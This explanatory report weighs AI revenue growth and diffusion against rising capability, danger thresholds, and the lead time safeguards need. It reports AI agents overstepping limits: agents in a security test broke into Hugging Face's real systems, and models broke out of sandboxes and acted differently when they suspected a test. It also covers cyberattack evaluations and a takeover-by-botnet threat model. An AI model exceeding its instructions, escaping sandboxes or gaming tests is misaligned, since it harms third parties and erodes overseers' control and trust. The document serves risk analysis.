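Counts of users or firms give equal weight to a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that runs agents all day. Mediasat reports that Anthropic has about 40 million customers, a thirtieth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Yet Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI took in about $10 billion.

The best revenue figures are Anthropic's, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November. Most of the quarterly numbers in this table come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the annual total of $4.59 billion, reported in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), minus the earlier quarters.

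| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | Growth over the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | – |
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | about 45% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown the biggest open question about the company. Revenue might keep growing exponentially, or demand for its coding agent and other products might be close to saturation. Revenue grew by $6.9 billion in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third, as one would expect just after the inflection point of an S-shaped curve.

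The October figures are evidence against saturation. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its latest sales scaled up to a full year) rose by $10 billion that month to $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. That is 14% in a month, equivalent to about 48% a quarter, so growth didn't slow any further. The growth in the table looks more like a two-quarter burst followed by a return to the pace of late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

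Most of this growth seems to come from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue over the past twelve months grew about thirteenfold. If the retention figure covers all customers, those earlier customers account for roughly 70% of today's revenue. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also grew, from about 950 to 11,900.

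The limit on the number of customers for AI is already visible. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), so that group cannot double. Spending per customer has much more room to grow. Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and its own annualised revenue is 0.2% of that. Companies selling shares have an incentive to describe large markets, and Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth may not continue as the market matures, because customers could spend less or switch to cheaper or freely available models.

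OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) took the $10 billion figure from an unnamed person, though Mediasat later attributed the same quarterly figure to OpenAI's finance chief. Revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost tripled from a year earlier. Those two figures imply that growth sped up, having averaged only about 25% a quarter over the preceding nine months. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also describes the increase as a rebound from slower growth.

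Reports conflict on OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives both $50 billion and $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. A $10 billion quarter averages $40 billion a year, and with growth of 50% a quarter, annualised revenue would be about $49 billion by the end of the quarter. Anthropic's apparent lead is also uncertain because it counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

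OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half, so revenue per weekly user roughly doubled. Businesses now provide most of that revenue, and some of them never open ChatGPT, so revenue per user is only a crude guide to how much each person uses it. Paying users also grew faster than weekly users. By IT之家's figures, they rose about 70%, from about 59 million in February 2026 to over 100 million in December, while weekly users grew by a third. But only about 8.5% of weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

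Revenue can also understate the growth in use, because prices fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

### The case that diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that the spread of AI matters more than its capability. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and diffusion, the much slower process by which people and organisations learn to use them. AI changes society only through diffusion, so a sudden rise in capability need not cause a sudden change in the world.

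"AI as Normal Technology" gives several reasons why AI use spreads slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, organisations need evidence that a system works under real conditions, and laws often require it. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Organisations also have to change how they work. When factories replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole buildings around many small motors.

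Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the huge user numbers by citing an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. McKinsey's flat profit figure fits this account. So does the May 2026 argument in Faster, Please! that a new record for autonomous work would not by itself persuade large American companies to give agents control.

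The argument is strongest for economic effects, and Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute it. Software companies adopted coding agents quickly because programmers can test the results and undo mistakes, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast hospitals, courts or power companies will adopt AI.

### How capable systems can matter before they spread

A company can copy software at almost no cost, an advantage that electric motors lacked. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that watch a user's email and calendar, browse the web on their own remote computers and, with the user's approval, make payments. By December, OpenAI had extended them to its $20-a-month plan worldwide and switched them on by default for its largest business customers, Mediasat reports. Europeans on the more expensive plans, whom OpenAI had left out at first, waited less than three months.

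A product update can give millions of people an AI agent without each organisation having to deliberate at length. But people with access may not use it, and an agent that asks before every payment still works at a human pace. Running more copies of an agent also requires more chips. Anthropic's expenses jumped in the third quarter partly because it had to rent computing power on short contracts at much higher prices.

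A more serious objection to the diffusion argument is that AI companies use their strongest systems before anyone else can. Anthropic says about 30,000 agents run at a time on its main internal platform, or nearly six for each of the roughly 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. According to Financial Express, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code that month. By that measure, adoption inside Anthropic is almost complete, while only 22% of American firms use AI.

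The usual obstacles to adopting AI are weak inside AI companies, where staff understand the models, can fix them when they fail and don't need a regulator's approval to try a new one. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as saying that automating AI research is the company's core business plan, and that the company would lose to its rivals without this automation. The prospectus itself warns investors that using AI to speed up the company's research may increase its models' capabilities faster than its ability to make them safe.

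Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research has bottlenecks too, and METR did find that people still direct the work at Anthropic. Such bottlenecks may limit how quickly AI speeds up research, but the speedup doesn't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. A model could help build its successor and become obsolete before a hospital had decided whether to buy it.

Public adoption figures also don't reflect the risk of harms that need only one capable user. An attacker who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't need the public's trust or a reorganised workplace. Slow adoption may even help the attacker, if the power company takes years to start using the defensive tools that AI makes possible.

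### Risks that grow with use and risks that don't

The number of accidents depends directly on how many AI systems are in use. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in every million tasks. If 30,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, they cause an accident about every three days. Ten times as many agents would cause three a day. Better models can offset this growth. If the number of tasks grows by 50% in a year and the accident rate per task halves, accidents fall by a quarter. Job losses, routine fraud and dependence on a few suppliers also grow mainly with use. For these risks, adoption curves are the ones to watch, and slow adoption gives people time to adjust.

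When one determined person could do great harm, the risk depends on the chance that a system has at least one user who would try. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try, and that a single attempt would succeed. For a system with n users, that chance is 1 − 0.9999^n.

| Users | Chance of at least one who would do great harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

This chance also follows a curve with a ceiling, but the curve levels off at a tiny fraction of the user numbers discussed above, so the chance would be almost the same with 100 million users as with a billion. Limiting a dangerous system to a thousand users would reduce it a great deal, especially if the company checked who they were. In practice most attempts fail, which raises the number of users at which the curve levels off, but a more capable system lowers that number again.

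The danger that a company loses control of its own agents depends even less on public adoption, because it can arise before the company releases the model. More agents can do more, but 30,000 copies of the same model wouldn't fail independently, because they share the same flaws. If one misbehaves in some situation, many others may too. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research likewise depends on the best systems inside a few companies and the chips available to run them. If ChatGPT's user numbers stopped growing, these risks would fall only if the lost revenue eventually forced the companies to spend less on research.

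## When a rising capability becomes a serious risk

Some risks depend on whether and when the best systems reach a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a system could cause a specified serious harm if safeguards failed. A ceiling on capability reduces such a risk only if the ceiling is below the threshold or not far above it.

### How long a ceiling delays the danger

Take the earlier S-curve that starts at 1, at first doubles every four months, and has a ceiling of 1,000. Solving the logistic formula for time gives the moment when it crosses a threshold T:

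t = (1/r) · ln[T(K − N0)/(N0(K − T))].

N0 is the starting value, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate, here about 0.173 a month. Without a ceiling, the formula simplifies to t = (1/r) · ln(T/N0).

| Threshold | Exponential curve crosses it | Logistic curve crosses it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | after 26.6 months | after 27.2 months | under 1 month |
| 500 | after 35.9 months | after 39.9 months | 4 months |
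| 900 | after 39.3 months | after 52.5 months | 13 months |
| above 1,000 | after 39.9 months or more | never | – |

The delay depends almost entirely on how high the threshold (T) is relative to the ceiling (K). It is about log2(1/(1 − T/K)) times the early doubling time, so a threshold at half the ceiling gives a delay of one doubling time. In this example, the delay reaches a year only if the threshold is at least 87.5% of the ceiling, and two years only if it is above 98%.

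To show that a plateau will prevent some harm, people therefore have to estimate the ceiling and the threshold for that harm in the same units. Signs of a slowdown aren't enough. In the example, the percentage growth rate has already halved when the capability reaches 500, but the capability still passes 900 about a year later. Anyone who expects a plateau to delay a harm has to show that the threshold is close to the ceiling. Someone who thinks the plateau is irrelevant has to show that the ceiling is at least about twice the threshold. Different harms have different thresholds, so the same plateau could prevent one harm and come too late to prevent another.

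The delays would be much longer on some other S-curves. On a Gompertz curve with the same start, ceiling and initial growth rate, the capability reaches 100 after 44 months and 500 after 92. But the slowdown would be visible much sooner, because the growth rate would already be a third lower when the capability reached 10. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, so they haven't followed such a curve.

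Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, and this uncertainty affects the timing more when growth is near a ceiling. If the true threshold is 900 instead of 450, the exponential curve crosses it four months later and the logistic curve almost 14 months later.

### Why a smooth curve can bring a sudden risk

Many harmful projects succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The table shows this for a task of 32 steps.

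| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.99% |

As reliability per step rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, success on the whole task rises about 21-fold. On a chart of reliability per step, this rise would look like the end of an S-curve, because reliability can't go above 100%. Someone watching that chart could conclude that progress was nearly over just as the system became able to finish the task.

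The last column matters for misuse, because an attacker who can try again without being caught needs only one success. A system with 90% reliability per step may already be good enough for such an attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has a task of this kind, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

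In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would imply a reliability of 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would imply 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. But with only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could easily be luck.

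This change was hard to foresee from the general time horizon. METR's estimates rose only from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to roughly 16 for Mythos Preview, while the number of finished attacks went from none in ten to three and then six. Developers also release models at intervals, so even steady progress in the laboratory can look like a jump from outside.

### Where the independence assumption fails

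AISI's averages suggest that the steps aren't equally hard. If they were, and a run ended at the first failed step, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a reliability of about 95% per step. It would then finish slightly more than one run in five, and the chance of no finishes in ten runs would be about 9%. This is weak evidence, but it fits a simulation with a few later steps that are much harder than the rest. A model that lacks the skill for one of those steps will fail there every time, so repeating the attack won't help. Once a new model has the skill, the success rate can rise even faster than the table suggests.

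Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. If an agent with 90% reliability per step can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99%. Its chance of finishing the task rises from 3% to 72%, although each attempt at a step is still only 90% reliable.

A model can easily retry failed steps in AISI's simulations because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a well-defended network, one mistake might end the attack. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already has access. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

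### How fast cyber capability has grown

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

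The change in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months greatly affects when a capability would reach any given threshold. A threshold of 16 times the present level is four doublings away, which would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

But like METR, AISI has nearly run out of hard tasks. The longest in this set takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI measured how long people take for only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

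Older cyber tests show how quickly a capability can go from absent to common. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

### Which thresholds companies have declared reached

AI companies set their own danger thresholds, with stricter safeguards for models that reach them. Here is where the main ones stood in late November 2026.

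| Area | Company's threshold | Declared reached? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | OpenAI's "Critical" level | Yes, for Astra, on 1 September 2026 |
| Cyber | Anthropic's Tier 2 | No, as of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Biology | Anthropic's CB-1, help with making known weapons | Yes, including for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September |
| Biology | Anthropic's CB-2, help with developing novel weapons | No, as of Mythos 5.2 |
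| AI research | Anthropic's doubling of the pace of progress | Yes, on 10 November, because of expected future models |

**Cyber.** In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

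Anthropic defines its Tier 2 differently, as the ability to run whole cyber operations autonomously, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep access. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cyber work, doesn't meet this definition. So the two companies' different conclusions don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

**Biology.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, explains the two biology thresholds. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

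Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 after an exercise in which teams used the model to plan difficult scientific projects. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed it.

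**AI research.** Anthropic's position on AI research changed within seven weeks. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. On 9 November, Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold either, though it called this assessment uncertain. In its statement to investors the next day, it also counted expected acceleration, as its policy allows. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two November statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future research.

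Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28, and about a third of its repeated calculations gave 2 or more. His objection seems partly right, because an estimate so close to the threshold can't support a confident conclusion that the model hasn't crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

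Anthropic's AI research threshold is based on the speed of progress, while the cyber and biology thresholds are based on levels of capability. Progress on an S-curve eventually slows, so a company could cross the AI research threshold and later drop back below it, though the models it had built in the meantime would keep their capabilities.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Such changes may be justified, but they mean that when a company declares a threshold crossed depends partly on how it words the threshold.

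### Harm before any declared threshold

Some harm has come before these declarations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had acted on real systems during security tests. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* describes growing scrutiny of both companies over agents that went beyond their instructions.

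Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident, which happened before OpenAI had declared any model Critical. In response to its own incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It is too late for a ceiling on AI capability, wherever it lies, to prevent risks of this kind.

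### What the biology evidence shows

The best experiment on biological risk found less danger than test scores had suggested. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

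Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

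The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), but that difference narrowly missed significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

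The results fit a chain of steps in which every step must succeed. More than half of the participants could grow cells, but only about 6% completed all three core tasks. AI can therefore help a lot with an easy step but barely change how many people finish. A later model that solved the hardest step could change that number much more. The AI models in this trial often made errors when analysing DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer.

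Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the people using them. The laboratory and computer results can both be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work.

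Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case. It tested models from mid-2025, and people have since had more practice with AI. Its participants were also beginners, and trained scientists may need AI's help with fewer steps. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This suggests that scientists are worth watching as well as beginners, though it doesn't establish what the blocked scientists intended. No comparable laboratory trial has yet tested the models of late 2026.

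### Capability is only one part of harm

For a given type of misuse, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

attempts × chance of getting past safeguards × chance of success.

Capability mainly affects the last factor, so harm can fall as capability rises if safeguards improve enough. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year, safeguards stop 99% of them, and 30% of the rest succeed. Three attacks then succeed each year. If a better model doubles the chance of success to 60%, but safeguards now stop 99.9% of attempts, the number of successful attacks falls by four-fifths, to an average of 0.6 a year.

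The number of attempts depends on who has access and whether they want to do harm. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which can do more in biology and cyber security. A test of the underlying model's capability gives the same result for both, but their risks differ.

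As with accidents, the harm from agents that act without authorisation depends on how many are running, but more capable agents don't necessarily misbehave more often. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by breaking out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 broke out in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

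This would be very good news if the models behaved the same way outside tests, but some of the improvement may be an effect of the test. The 5.2 models suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their real behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection, including blocking and monitoring, because the Hugging Face incident showed that a sandbox alone isn't enough.

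Defenders can use the same capabilities. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in a statement reproduced by Help Net Security that each new generation of Claude had left fewer flaws for the next to find. Better models can make attacks easier. They can also make attacks harder, but only if the organisation under attack repairs its systems in time.

Forecasters also expect harm to grow more slowly than capability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the biology trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given that result. A doubling would still be a very serious increase, and these are opinions about a hypothetical result.

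### A plateau at a dangerous level

If capability levels off above a danger threshold, the danger remains, and the cumulative risk of a catastrophe keeps rising. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is constant at 2% a year, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten years, 51% over 35 years and 64% over 50.

Access would probably widen too. Through most of 2025, the best models that anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones, and by July 2026 AISI had found that the gap was narrower. Even a short delay leaves followers well behind during rapid growth, but they nearly catch up once growth levels off. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, a developer eight months behind has about a quarter of the leader's capability at month 20 and 92% at month 60. A company that limits who uses its own model can't restrict a freely available one of nearly the same strength.

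A plateau does help defenders, because the capability they are guarding against stops advancing. If better safeguards halved the annual risk every five years, starting from 2%, the total chance of a catastrophe would never exceed about 14%, however long the capability lasted. While capability is still growing, the same safeguards may only keep the annual risk from rising.

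## What position on the curve means for the timing of safety work

A plateau gives defenders more time, but they have to plan before they know whether one is coming. How much warning they get depends on where AI is on the curve.

### Three positions on the curve

This table uses the earlier S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows how long ago capability was at half its present level. That is how much warning people would have if they noticed a danger when AI was halfway to the capability level at which it arises.

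| Capability | Gain per month | Growth rate per month | Time since half this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 | 17% | 4.0 months |
| 100 | 16 | 16% | 4.3 months |
| 500 | 43 | 9% | 6.3 months |
| 900 | 16 | 1.7% | 13.8 months |

At 10, well before the inflection point, people get the least warning, and capability gains so little each month that not much seems to be happening. They can't tell where they are on the curve from capability data, because the S-curve is still almost identical to an exponential. Only evidence about the causes of growth helps, such as how long the supply of chips, power and money can keep growing.

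At 500, the curve is at its inflection point, and capability is rising faster than at any other time. Capability still rises by 389 units over the following year, as much as in the year before, and reaches a danger threshold at 800 in only eight months. A fall in the percentage growth rate to about half its early level would suggest that the curve had reached this point. For METR's time horizons, that would mean doubling about every seven months instead of every 3.6. Several new models would have to come out before anyone could be confident of the slowdown, and a lasting change to slower exponential growth would look the same.

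Near the ceiling, at 900, people get more than a year of warning. The evidence should also be clearer, because much larger training runs would bring little improvement at several companies, including in unreleased models and on tests with plenty of unsolved tasks. METR found no sign of this at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### The lead-time rule

If a safeguard takes L months to build and capability doubles every D months, work has to start by the time capability reaches 2^(−L/D) of the danger threshold for the safeguard to be ready in time. The table shows this starting point as a percentage of the threshold.

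| Time the safeguard takes | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 56% | 59% | 74% |
| 12 months | 10% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.0% | 1.6% | 9% |

Work on a safeguard that takes two years to develop therefore has to start when capability is at 1/64 of the threshold if it doubles every four months, or at about 1/11 if it doubles every seven. At either level, the systems people can try will look far from dangerous.

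For example, suppose some harm requires a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which AI would reach around April 2027 at METR's latest rate. Work on a two-year safeguard should have started in April 2025, when the newly released o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. A planner who trusted METR's original seven-month doubling time would have waited for a horizon of about 15 hours, expecting growth from there to 167 hours to take two years. AI reached 15 hours around April 2026, which left only one year for two years of work.

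An S-curve changes the rule very little unless the threshold is close to the ceiling.

L can be long partly because governments are slow to act, a point Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up when AI research does.

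AI could also shorten L by helping with safety research. If it halved both L and D, work would have to start at the same level of capability as before. But Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because its success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. If D falls faster than L, work has to start at an even lower level of capability.

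### Acting now or waiting for better data

The case for acting early depends on the cost as well as the deadline. Let p be the probability that AI reaches the danger threshold, H the loss if it does so without a safeguard, e the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and C its cost. The expected losses are:

- never acting: pH
- acting now: C + p(1 − e)H.

Acting now is better than never acting if C is less than p·e·H.

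The harder comparison is with waiting until the last safe starting date and then acting unless the data show that AI will level off below the threshold. Let q be the chance that the data show this if it is true, and m the chance that waiting makes the safeguard too late. On average, waiting saves q(1 − p)C, because people sometimes learn they don't need the safeguard, but adds m·p·e·H in harm.

The next table uses invented numbers, with H = 100, p = 0.3 and e = 0.5. In the first case, q is 0.1 and m is 0.2. In the second, q is 0.8 and m is 0.02.

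| Expected loss | Cheap safeguard (C = 1), poor data | Costly safeguard (C = 10), good data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 30 | 30 |
| Act now | 16 | 25 |
| Wait, then decide | 18.9 | 19.7 |

Waiting is better in the second case because it often avoids a large cost and rarely means missing the deadline, whereas in the first case it saves almost nothing.

For safeguards that take a long time to build, q is likely to be very low. If capability doubles every four months, AI is at 1/64 of the threshold on the last safe date to start a two-year safeguard. If the ceiling were half the threshold, so that the danger never came, capability on that date would be at about 3% of the ceiling and therefore about 3% below the exponential, a gap that no existing measure of AI could detect. With a seven-month doubling time, the gap would be about 19%, which good data might reveal.

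If a precaution takes only three months, though, an S-curve with that low a ceiling would flatten noticeably before anyone had to start. So people can reasonably wait for the data before taking quick precautions, but they have to decide on slow ones without knowing the shape of the curve.

The case for waiting is also stronger if a precaution is hard to reverse or badly aimed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Chan and colleagues write that fast progress may push governments into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

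These objections apply much more to a halt in development than to hiring auditors, protecting models from theft or collecting better data. Such preparations are relatively cheap, and most of them would still be useful if AI progress levelled off.

### Who wants to slow down, and who doesn't

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

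If time horizons are a fair guide, capability would increase 3- to 10-fold in 6 to 12 months at METR's latest rate. By the lead-time rule, any safeguard against that botnet was already late when Amodei wrote if it takes more than a year to put in place. But he gives no calculation for his dates, and a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into the ability to take over the internet.

Others at Anthropic were more alarmed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) covers the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae notes that Amodei's diagnosis was nearly the same, but that he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators in. The AI Futures Project's forecasts support the same urgency, since the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027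 unless someone deliberately slows development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains this belief, and asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone. The question is fair because the argument about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that they join and others can verify.

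Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. They recommend building resilience by strengthening defences and improving the reporting of incidents, so that society can absorb harms nobody predicted. They oppose strict limits on who can build powerful models because they think such limits would concentrate the technology in a few companies and so make society more fragile. Their approach has the advantage of not depending on a prediction of the curve. It is weakest against harms that could begin inside an AI company before anyone outside has had time to adapt.

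Someone can doubt that AI will keep improving quickly and still support a slowdown. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that larger language models won't lead to general intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump's reason was that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

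The value of being first also depends on the curve. If AI levels off soon, followers nearly catch up and a lead is worth less. If progress keeps accelerating, a small lead could be decisive, but the leader also has less time to make its own systems safe.

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a cascade of AI-discovered breakthroughs in deep learning could begin as soon as 2027. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which is now old, the combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic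 acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

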